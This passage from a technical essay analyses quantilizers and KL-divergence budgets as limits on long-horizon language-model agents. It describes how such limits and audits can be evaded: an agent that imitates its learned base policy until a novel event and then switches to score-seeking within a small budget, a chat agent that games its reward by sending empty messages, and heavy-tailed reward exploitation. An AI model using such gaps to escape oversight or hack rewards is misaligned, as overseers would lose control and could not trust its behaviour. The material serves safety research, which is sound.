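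The gain per game is small because a sequence can reach the top 1% by doing slightly better than usual in many games, and there are far more sequences like that than sequences of outstanding moves. The agent gets closer to plain imitation as the number of games grows. With $N$ games, it gains $2.67/\sqrt{N}$ per game, which is under 0.03 for 10,000 games.

If the agent instead quantilizes each game separately, it gains 2.67 in every game and about 267 in total. Its probability ratio for the whole sequence is $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$.

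| | One selection over the sequence | One selection in each game |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain (standard deviations of one game) | about 27 | about 267 |
| Gain per game | 0.27 | 2.67 |
| Maximum divergence over the sequence (nats) | 4.6 | 460 |
| Cost factor if costs add up over independent games | at most 100 | at most 100 |
| Cost factor if costs can depend on the whole sequence | at most 100 | at most $10^{200}$ |

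If the costs are independent, the agent can gain ten times as much with the same guarantee. An adversary placing the hidden cost must then attach it to particular moves in particular games, and does the most damage by choosing the move whose own probability has grown by the largest factor. If no move is more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, the total cost is therefore at most 100 times the base policy's. Taylor's optimality theorem for a single decision applies to each game, so the best rule under this limit is to quantilize each game separately.

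An agent that selects once over the whole sequence also guards against harm from combinations of moves. If no such harm exists, it gives up 90% of the possible gain unnecessarily. The agent that selects in every game has no useful guarantee against such harm, because a bound with a factor of $10^{200}$ is too loose to rule out any harm. Whether to quantilize each game or the whole sequence therefore depends mainly on the hidden cost, which is what the designer knows least about.

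The amount of computation also differs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* counts the computation that quantilization requires as a drawback, since an agent has to draw many samples to get a few bits of selection. But when an agent selects only once, over the whole sequence, this requirement also limits how strongly it can optimize. To gain an average of 267 points that way, it would need the best of around $10^{156}$ sequences, which no computer could ever draw. Selecting in each game takes about 100 draws per game, or 10,000 in all.

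### Trading gain against the guarantee

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. This seems right for a single decision, because $q$ sets both the strength of the selection and the size of the guarantee. But over many decisions, two agents with the same guarantee can differ greatly in power.

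Suppose the designer can't assume independence and allows a total factor of 100. We can compare one selection over the whole trajectory at $q = 0.01$ with selection at each step, using the smallest fraction that the limit allows. Each step again adds an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1.

| Horizon | Per-step $q$ | Total gain, per-step | Total gain, one selection at $q = 0.01$ |
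|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 13.5 | 84.3 |

The single selection always gains more than per-step selection, and its lead grows with the horizon. Over 100 steps, the per-step agent never takes an action in the bottom 4.5%. The base policy avoids such actions for a whole episode only 1% of the time, so the per-step agent uses its entire factor of 100 to exclude trajectories with even one poor move, however good the rest is. The single-selection agent uses the same factor to choose trajectories with high totals, which can include an occasional poor move.

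Taylor's optimality theorem, applied to whole trajectories, guarantees this ordering for any distribution of scores. Per-step selection is better only when independence allows a much smaller $q$ or the agent can't evaluate whole trajectories.

MIRI mentions another possible way to improve the trade-off, which Taylor calls targeted-impact quantilization. The designer requires the agent to have a low impact only in a specified domain, and may then get more of the benefit of maximization without a proportional cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports some confusion about where the improvement comes from, since the technique seems to produce the same algorithm as before. It would be unwise to rely on the technique for a long horizon without working out the bound separately.

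### When independence is credible

A designer who wants to use the factor $1/q$ for per-step selection has to defend three claims:

- Earlier actions don't change the situations that come later. Outside events may still link the situations, as when bad weather affects a whole week of deliveries, because the agent's selection doesn't change the weather.
- The base policy would act in the same way whatever the agent did earlier.
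- The harm from one decision is the same whatever the other decisions were, so that the total is a plain sum.

The first claim doesn't hold for a stock trader, since every trade changes the portfolio and may move the price. It also doesn't hold for repeated edits to one piece of software.

The claim about the base policy is easier to overlook. A model that predicts a person's next action from their previous ones may treat a bold action as evidence that the person is bold. Suppose the base policy makes a bold first choice one time in ten. It then takes a harmful action one time in a hundred after a bold choice and never after a cautious one, so it does harm in one episode in 1,000. If the bold choice and the harmful action both score highest, a per-step quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ always makes the bold choice and then does harm one time in ten. This is 100 times the base policy's rate, a factor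 of $1/q^2$, even if the world resets between the two decisions. A language model that reads its own earlier output has the same dependence on past actions unless the designer clears that output.

The claim that harm is a plain sum fails when there is a threshold. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proves that two strategies can have the same distribution of costs at every stage and still differ in how often they exceed a total budget. In its example, each of two stages costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected total is 1 for both strategies. One strategy incurs either both costs or neither, so its total is 2 half of the time. The other draws each stage's cost independently, so its total is 2 a quarter of the time.

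The bound of $k/q$ applies to the expected total, so correlations of this sort don't affect it. But it limits the chance of an unusually large total much less tightly. Suppose that the base policy does one unit of harm with probability 0.1 at each of ten independent decisions, and that quantilizing at $q = 0.5$ raises this probability to 0.2. The expected harm doubles, from 1 unit to 2. The chance of five or more units rises twentyfold, from 0.16% to 3.3%, and the chance of ten units rises by a factor of 1,024. If a firm can absorb four units of harm but goes bankrupt at five, bankruptcy is a cost that depends on the whole trajectory, even though the harm that causes it is a sum over individual decisions.

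This distinction also affects how an auditor can check an agent. As *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* points out, one can estimate an expected total from data on each stage separately. The chance of exceeding a budget depends on how the stages combine, and the paper computes it by simulating whole trajectories.

Independence can also be partial. If everything, including the base policy's memory, returns to its starting condition after every five decisions, the episode in the running example splits into two separate blocks. When costs depend on the state reached, the factors within each block are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the bound for the whole episode falls from about 2.05 to 0.124. When the cost within each block can depend on all five actions in any way, the bound falls from 10.24 to 0.32. These reductions require a complete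 reset, so restarting the program is not enough if the agent's files, bank balance or promises to customers remain.

### Many separate episodes

Independence is most plausible between separate episodes, such as requests from unconnected customers to an agent that keeps no memory of them. If the agent makes one selection per episode and the harms add up, the expected total harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution, for any number of episodes.

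The total still grows with the number of episodes. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes and the agent is a 0.01-quantilizer, so its chance of causing a disaster in any one episode is at most one in 10,000. Over 10,000 episodes, the base policy's expected number of disasters is 0.01, and the agent's can be as high as 1. If the agent's chance is one in 10,000 in every episode, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with 1% for the base policy.

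A designer should therefore choose $q$ with the agent's whole period of use in mind. If the base policy's chance of disaster is $p$ per episode, there are $N$ episodes and the acceptable lifetime risk is $R$, the bound requires $q \ge Np/R$. With the same figures and an acceptable risk of 5%, the smallest permissible $q$ is 0.2. The calculation holds whether or not disasters in different episodes are statistically independent, because the chance of at least one disaster is never higher than the expected number of disasters.

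The calculation fails for harm that no single episode can cause, as in the earlier example of a risky trading position that does damage only after five consecutive days. At $q = 0.1$, five daily selections can make the five-day sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base policy, even if each day passes its own audit with a factor of 10. Selecting a whole day's trading at once still helps, because it keeps the exponent at five. If the agent selected each of 50 daily trades separately, the exponent would be 250.

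## Measuring divergence from the base policy over an episode

The bounds so far assume that we know $q$ and the number of selections. Trained agents usually have no such figures, because training adjusts their probabilities directly, without an explicit cut. For an agent built on a language model, we can instead compare its probabilities with the original base policy's at every token (a word or piece of a word) and add up the differences over an episode. This gives the agent's total KL divergence, which a designer can compare with a selection budget, the largest total the designer will accept.

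### The chain rule

The probability ratio of a trajectory is the product of the ratios of its actions, because the world's responses cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If we then average over the trajectories that the agent produces, we get the chain rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{Q(a_t\mid h_t)}{P(a_t\mid h_t)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

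The second step holds because, at each history $h_t$, the average log ratio of the agent's next action is by definition the KL divergence at that history. The trajectory's KL divergence is therefore the expected sum of the per-step divergences. This holds exactly, even if the steps aren't independent. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states the rule for text generated token by token, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states it for an agent's whole lifetime.

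We can check the rule on the three-choice example, where $q = 1/2$ and the base policy flips a fair coin for each choice.

| Expected divergence (nats) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory, selected once | 0.131 | 0.216 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| Re-planned at every step | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.693 | 0.955 |
| Per-step | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.079 |

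The whole-trajectory agent's total divergence is $\ln 2$, the same as for a single selection at $q = 1/2$, and is spread unevenly over the three choices. The per-step agent's total is three times as large.

The expectation is over histories that the agent reaches, so we have to run the agent to measure it. We can't use text written by the base policy instead, because that text may never include the situations where the agent and the base policy differ. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) points out that comparing many agents takes a lot of computation, because every agent has to score every other agent's runs.

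### Why a per-token average hides the total

A small divergence per token can become large over an episode. An average of 0.01 nats per token, which is about the divergence of a quantilizer that discards only the worst 1% of its options, adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens and 10,000 nats over a million. To stay within 20 nats over a million tokens, an agent would have to average at most 0.00002 nats per token.

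Some researchers report average divergence. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, gives the mean divergence per token within each completion, averaged over completions. This is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of token training has changed, but readers can't calculate a total from it without the completion lengths.

A limit on each token has the same weakness. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that a cap of $\delta$ nats per token allows up to $L\delta$ nats over an agent's turn of at most $L$ tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a bound that also grows in proportion to a token's position. That paper compares the model that generates training data with the model being updated, but the same arithmetic applies to divergence from the base policy.

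The average also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "2024" may take one to four tokens, and warns that the summed divergence for the same content can also differ. By the chain rule, however, merging two tokens into one combines their divergence terms without changing the sum. Totals should therefore differ only if the models assign different probabilities to the text.

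Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of lengthening an episode while keeping its total divergence budget fixed at 10 or 20 nats. Their agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. It used much of the budget early on to switch to empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies with a safe, neutral score. Continuing to send empty messages then added little divergence. Empty messages were about as frequent in longer chats as in shorter ones with the 10-nat budget, and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

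### Converting nats into probabilities

Suppose an event has probability $\varepsilon$ under the base policy and $p$ under the agent. Sort all trajectories into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. The total divergence $D$ is the divergence in the chance of the event plus the expected divergence within the two groups. The second part is never negative, so

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \le D.$$

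The largest $p$ that satisfies this is the limit on the event's new probability. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a simpler and slightly looser version is

$$p \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Making the event certain takes at least $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ nats. Since $e^{-20}$ is about 2 in a billion, 20 nats are enough for an event that rare. With 10 nats, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about one half. The last column shows how much tighter the limit would be if the same number of nats capped the maximum divergence.

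| Budget (nats) | KL limit, base probability one in a million | KL limit, one in a billion | KL limit, one in a trillion | Maximum-divergence limit, one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.00000011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% | 0.00000027% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | 39% | 0.0022% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 74% | 49% |

Under a KL budget, an event's rarity under the base policy gives little protection, because the limit on the event's probability depends only logarithmically on that rarity. Making an event a thousand times rarer lowers the limit from 52% to 39% for a 10-nat budget, whereas it would lower a maximum-divergence limit a thousandfold.

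An agent reaches the KL limit if it changes only how often the event happens and otherwise behaves as the base policy would. This requires full control over the event, so the true maximum may be lower if the event also depends on luck. A large total divergence means only that the limit no longer rules much out. It doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, since the divergence may have come from becoming competent.

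The inequality also lets an auditor use success rates to estimate the minimum total divergence, without needing token probabilities. If the base policy completes a task 1% of the time and the agent completes it 90% of the time, the agent's total divergence on that task is at least 3.8 nats. If the base policy's success rate is instead one in a million, the minimum is 12.1 nats, so the agent must have exceeded a 10-nat limit.

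### Rare trajectories with large costs

A limit on an event's probability doesn't limit expected hidden cost, because the event's cost may be enormous. The agent described earlier copies its base policy 99% of the time and otherwise does something that the base policy does once in a billion times, for a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If that act costs a billion units, the base policy's expected cost is 1 and the agent's is 10 million. If the maximum divergence, rather than the KL divergence, were 0.15 nats, the agent's expected cost would be at most 1.16.

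If the designer knows that an episode can't cost more than $B$, KL divergence does give a bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected cost rises by at most $B\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.15 nats this is 27% of $B$, which is a weak guarantee if $B$ is the cost of a catastrophe.

KL divergence still has an advantage over some alternatives, because if a policy has a finite KL divergence from its base policy, anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. They prove that an agent maximizing reward under a limit on that distance increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions. This is the opposite of what a designer wants if the reward is wrong in extreme cases.

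### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The same weakness affects the proxy score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true utility plus an error. They find that how far a policy can raise the average score with a small KL divergence depends on whether the score's distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a level $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

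If scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. This can be proved by raising the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average when $t$ is large. The divergence is roughly $(c/t)\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the base probability of a score above $t$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows.

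Suppose the base policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. An agent that scores above 10,000 in one episode in a thousand raises its average by more than 10 and has a divergence of about 0.02 nats. Rarer and more extreme exploitation of the score produces the same gain with less divergence. If the agent instead scores above a million once in 100,000 episodes, its average still rises by more than 10, but its divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

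If the score has a light tail, any limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Kwa and colleagues use the chain rule to extend the heavy-tailed result to language models, so it holds even when divergence is summed over a whole text. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence and no more true utility than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

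They prove similar results for an agent that conditions on a score above some threshold, like a quantilizer, whose threshold rises as $q$ shrinks. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected utility returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected utility grows without limit, provided utility has no upper limit. Stricter selection therefore does no lasting harm even in the heavy-tailed case, but this depends on independence, which hidden costs that rise with the score would violate.

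The weakest assumption behind the favourable results is that error and utility are independent. The results can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of utility. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad outcomes but noisy for ordinary ones, so the highest scores come from ordinary outcomes with large positive errors. They think error and utility are probably dependent in practice, which would explain why earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that too much optimization reduces true performance, even though rewards appear light-tailed.

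The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad low-divergence policies exist, but not that training finds them. To see whether the theorem's heavy-tail premise was realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (networks trained to score text as human raters would) with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous.

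They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. An agent that used the best one they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score, which is very little for that much divergence. This was reassuring about two small models in 2024, but we can't extend it to current reward models, or to rewards such as trading profit, where heavy tails are well documented.

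*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures ranging from KL divergence to maximum divergence. It proves that a fixed Rényi budget bounds inflation of the proxy score for a class of heavy tails. That class excludes power laws like the $1/t^3$ example, and bounding the proxy score doesn't by itself bound hidden cost. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for KL-regularized learning with imperfect models, but only with light-tailed noise, and leaves heavy tails to future work.

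### Taking the measurement

For a language-model agent, the chain rule gives a simple procedure:

1. Run the agent on the tasks it will face, with the sampling settings it will use.
2. For every token the agent writes, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the base policy from the logarithm of its probability under the agent, given the same history. Skip user messages and tool outputs, which neither policy chose.
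3. Add up the differences within each episode, then average the totals over episodes.

Tang and Munos call this the vanilla estimate. It is correct on average but noisy. They compare it with a variance-reduced estimate and a squared estimate. The variance-reduced estimate is also correct on average and usually less noisy. The squared estimate has a small error when the two policies are close, but it remains biased no matter how many samples one takes.

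None of these estimates can detect a trajectory that never appears in the sample. The agent that causes a one-in-a-billion disaster 1% of the time has a true divergence of 0.15 nats, but an audit of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of missing every disaster, and an audit of 300 still has a 5% chance. When an audit misses them all, the vanilla estimate is slightly below zero and the variance-reduced estimate is almost exactly zero.

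An auditor who can see all the next-token probabilities can do better by calculating the exact divergence at each visited history. If the route to the disaster begins with an unusual token at a point that every episode passes, the divergence calculated there will reflect the token's raised probability even if the agent never chooses it during the audit. Tang and Munos note that the same exact calculation over whole texts is infeasible because there are too many possible texts.

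The total divergence measured over tokens can also overstate how much the agent's actions diverge from the base policy's. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the chain rule to split divergence into a part for the choice of action and a part for its wording. Suppose the base policy writes a command in four equivalent ways with equal probability, and the agent always uses one of them. This adds $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, per command and 139 nats over 100 commands, without changing what the agent does. Since the wording part is never negative, the token total is an upper bound on the divergence in actions, but it can be a very loose one.

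The base policy may also distort the measured divergence. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robot controllers trained to imitate experts. Away from the demonstrations, the imitators became far too confident in their predictions, which made the divergence grow extremely large. A large divergence can therefore reflect an overconfident base policy in an unfamiliar situation. An overly uncertain base policy causes the more dangerous error of making the divergence too small, because it may give non-negligible probability to acts that its demonstrators would never commit.

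A falling divergence late in an episode isn't reassuring either. *TurnOPD* (2026), which studies training a student model to match a teacher over long tasks, finds that the measured divergence tends to shrink as the text grows. It suggests this happens because the existing text increasingly determines the next token, which can mask real disagreement about the remaining decisions. The chat experiment had a similar pattern, in which the silence after the switch added much less divergence than the switch itself.

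### Penalties during training

Developers commonly control divergence with a penalty instead of a fixed budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as maximizing the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The score is usually given at the end of the text, while the penalty is applied at each token and sums to the total penalty for the text.

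A penalty of this kind trades reward against divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that does at least as well as the base policy on the penalized objective has $\beta D \le 1$, so its total divergence is at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the limit is 1,000 nats. If the penalty applies to the average divergence over $T$ tokens, the limit on total divergence rises to $T/\beta$.

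Cohen and colleagues found it hard to tune a constant penalty per unit of divergence. Once their agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. They instead built a network that takes the episode's divergence budget as an input and can't exceed it.

Whether training sums or averages the divergence also determines how far episodes of different lengths can diverge. Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018), in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, compare the two for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method that limits how far each update can move an agent from its previous version. TRPO averages over steps, so with a threshold of 0.01 nats per step, a 10-step episode can diverge by 0.1 nats and a 1,000-step episode by 10 nats. A threshold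 on the sum would allow less change per step in longer episodes.

Whether divergence is summed or averaged over an episode matters because episodes often lengthen during training. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe a game where an unskilled agent dies early and a skilled one survives. A limit on average divergence per step would allow more total divergence as that agent improves. They concede that averaging can sometimes help performance, but their improvement guarantee requires the sum. A selection budget also requires the sum, but measured from the original base policy rather than from the previous update.

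A threshold on summed divergence can still miss long episodes if it applies to an average over tasks. If one task in 100 diverges by 1,000 nats and the others by almost none, the average is about 10 nats. The event inequality then holds for a task drawn at random, but it provides almost no information about the long task. An audit should therefore report totals separately for each type and length of task.

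Some training code doesn't enforce the penalty it appears to contain. Tang and Munos examined the common practice of estimating KL divergence from samples and using the estimate's gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) as the penalty. For the vanilla estimate, this gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. For the variance-reduced estimate, the gradient restrains the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$, at least for a single choice.

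That substitution matters for rare events. Suppose an agent half the time performs an act that has a one-in-a-billion chance under its base policy, and otherwise copies that policy. Its KL divergence is 9.7 nats, but the reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats and would be almost the same if the chance were one in a trillion. The reverse measure mainly penalizes an agent for abandoning what the base policy does, and barely depends on how unlikely the agent's new behaviour is under that policy.

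In a long sequence, an early token affects which histories come later. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a true sequence-level penalty attributes to each token all the divergence that follows it, whereas a token-level penalty counts only the divergence at that token. A token-level penalty therefore does not discourage a step that looks ordinary but leads to a situation where the agent diverges heavily.

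Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where it stayed close to its reference model. The variance-reduced penalty worked about as well as a correctly implemented one, while the gradient of the vanilla estimate did worst, with the most divergence for a given reward. When the trained model started far from its reference, correct sequence-level gradients reduced the total divergence faster than token-level ones. Long agent training is more likely to resemble the second case, so including a KL term in the code does not replace measuring the total divergence.

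### Long-horizon agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on long-horizon agents has used KL penalties mostly to aid training. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient of $10^{-4}$ and a fixed base model as the reference. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model's outputs lost most of their variety and its gradients became thousands of times larger than in the penalized runs. They ran each variant only once, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss, and it supports keeping a penalty for stability. However, the coefficient is very weak as a limit on selection. Even if it applied to the full sum over the episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, it would guarantee only a total below 10,000 nats.

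*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training with and without a KL term and found no noticeable effect on training dynamics, as judged by success rates. This would be a reasonable basis for dropping the term if performance were the only concern, but two agents with equal success rates can differ greatly in how often they do something rare and harmful.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) comes close to measuring total divergence over long agent runs. It compared runs by base models and models trained with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks and a tool-use benchmark. It matched runs of the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%, and calculated a cumulative log-likelihood ratio for each run without dividing by length. The gap between trained and base models was 185.9 nats on the command-line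 tasks and 805.8 nats on the tool-use benchmark.

The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but it assigned the complete trajectories much lower probability. A per-token average hides this accumulation. The published gaps are differences between matched groups of runs, not KL divergences, so we can't use them in the event inequality. Some of the gap may also come from wording, but the gaps do indicate the scale involved. A true KL total of 186 nats would be enough for the trained policy to always produce an event that the base policy produces once in $10^{80}$ episodes.

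## Checking whether a fixed KL budget holds when the base policy is learned

The designer wants the agent to stay close to what trusted people would do, and a fixed limit on an episode's total divergence doesn't loosen as the episode gets longer. But the limit applies to divergence from a base policy, which for most current agents is a model trained to predict what those people do. Cohen and colleagues, who ran the chat experiment with the silent teacher, argue that an agent can stay within a modest budget measured from the model while doing things the people never would.

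Here, the demonstrator is the trusted person, and the predictor is the model trained on that person's behaviour and used as the base policy.

### Close to the predictor, far from the person

Two policies can each be close to a third in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other. Training a predictor normally minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{demonstrator}\|\text{predictor})$. If the demonstrator never deletes a backup but the predictor gives this a chance of one in 1,000, that divergence is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because the agent sometimes deletes the backup. An agent that deletes the backup every time uses 6.9 nats of its KL budget.

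Training heavily penalizes a predictor for giving almost no probability to actions the demonstrator takes, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. The second kind of error is the one an optimizing agent can exploit.

More data gradually reduces these errors in familiar situations, but there is no data for unfamiliar ones, so a careful predictor has to keep many possibilities open there. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It raises the weight of candidates that predicted the observed actions well, and its prediction is the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. Their version is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method whose candidates are all possible prediction programs. Each extra bit of program length halves a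 candidate's prior weight.

The argument then has five steps:

1. For any candidate, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens and afterwards predicts actions that score highly on the agent's proxy score. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits of code, its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
2. Until $E$ happens for the first time, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
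3. Adding up over all candidates, programs that switch to seeking a high score have at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ first happens.
4. From then on, the predictor gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that a score-seeking agent gives it. The agent's total divergence after $E$ is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats, however long it continues.
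5. If nothing is urgent, the agent can imitate the predictor until such an event occurs, which costs nothing, and then switch with its whole budget unspent.

A coin-flipping example shows why the KL divergence stops growing. Suppose that after $E$ the demonstrator would flip a fair coin for each choice between 0 and 1. The predictor assigns almost all its weight to this behavior, but assigns $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, to a demonstrator who always chooses 1 after $E$. The agent always chooses 1.

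| Choices after the event | Divergence from the predictor (nats) | Divergence from the demonstrator (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| 30 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 693 |

The predictor treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the demonstrator. After 20 1s in a row, it gives equal weight to the two explanations, and all later 1s together add only another 0.7 nats to the KL divergence from the predictor. A budget of 14 nats would run out after 20 choices if measured from the demonstrator, but it never runs out if measured from the predictor.

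Switching from KL divergence to maximum divergence doesn't help, because step 4 already limits the ratio of every individual sequence. The agent's expected hidden cost is still at most $2^\Delta$ times the predictor's, but the predictor's expected hidden cost in an unfamiliar situation may be much higher than the demonstrator's.

This problem arises from optimizing against a predictor, and it doesn't imply that a predictor is dangerous by itself. Someone who only samples from the predictor will see the score-seeking behaviour rarely, about in proportion to its small weight. Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, defend plain imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk, and explain why they think each is mistaken.

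### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $U$ be a computable score between 0 and 1 for complete histories of $m$ steps, $\xi$ the predictor, and $h$ the history up to the moment when $E$ happens for the first time. Let $v$ be any target below the best expected score that is achievable from there. Then some policy $\pi$ has an expected score above $v$ and satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\xi) \le \big(d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))\big)\ln 2.$$

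The published theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, this makes the limit about twice as large as the one the proof supports, so the published version is still true.

$K$ stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The terms mean the following:

- $K(U)$ is the length of a program for the score. If the score is just the sum of the agent's rewards, this is very short.
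- $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognizes the event.
- $v\,\xi(h)$ is the target multiplied by the probability that $\xi$ gave to the history so far. The score-seeking program needs this number to know when its search has found a good enough policy. We can choose $v$ to make the product simple, at the price of aiming a little lower. Even if the history had a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, a few dozen bits would describe a suitable number.
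- $d$ is a constant for the remaining code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

The divergence covers every step from the event to the end of the agent's life, under whichever observations make it largest.

The bound has no separate term for the horizon or for the amount of training data. More data uses up the simple events, so the ones still to come are more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies only on the agent's step counter. Each time the counter reaches a new number, that is an event that has never happened before, and some later number always has a very short description.

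The theorem doesn't establish which budgets are safe. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes of code. If the score-seeking program needed 100 extra bytes, the theorem's limit would be 555 nats, and the theorem wouldn't show that an agent with a 20-nat budget can switch with certainty. The agent could still switch with a probability of 3.6% (20 divided by 555) by randomizing once at the start, since mixing a policy with the predictor reduces its divergence at least proportionally. A training penalty that guarantees only a total below 1,000 nats leaves room for about 180 bytes of code.

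Three assumptions limit what we can conclude about real agents. The first is that the predictor is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary as machine learning becomes more careful. This seems right about the direction of the danger, but it doesn't establish how much probability a particular neural network assigns to simple behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

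The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and training might not find it. It establishes that the policy scores highly, not that it causes harm. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal scores are dangerous, for example because an agent could secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of how people reward it. If even the highest-scoring policies for a task are harmless, the theorem is no cause for concern.

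### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues ran the chat experiment to test whether a real predictor is this easy to redirect. The agent played the teacher, and its base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model not fine-tuned to follow instructions. The same model wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier rated each reply from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

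At every token, the agent's network chose what fraction of its remaining KL budget to use. The agents trained for 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually from zero during the first half. Cohen and colleagues then trained agents for another 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because that agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

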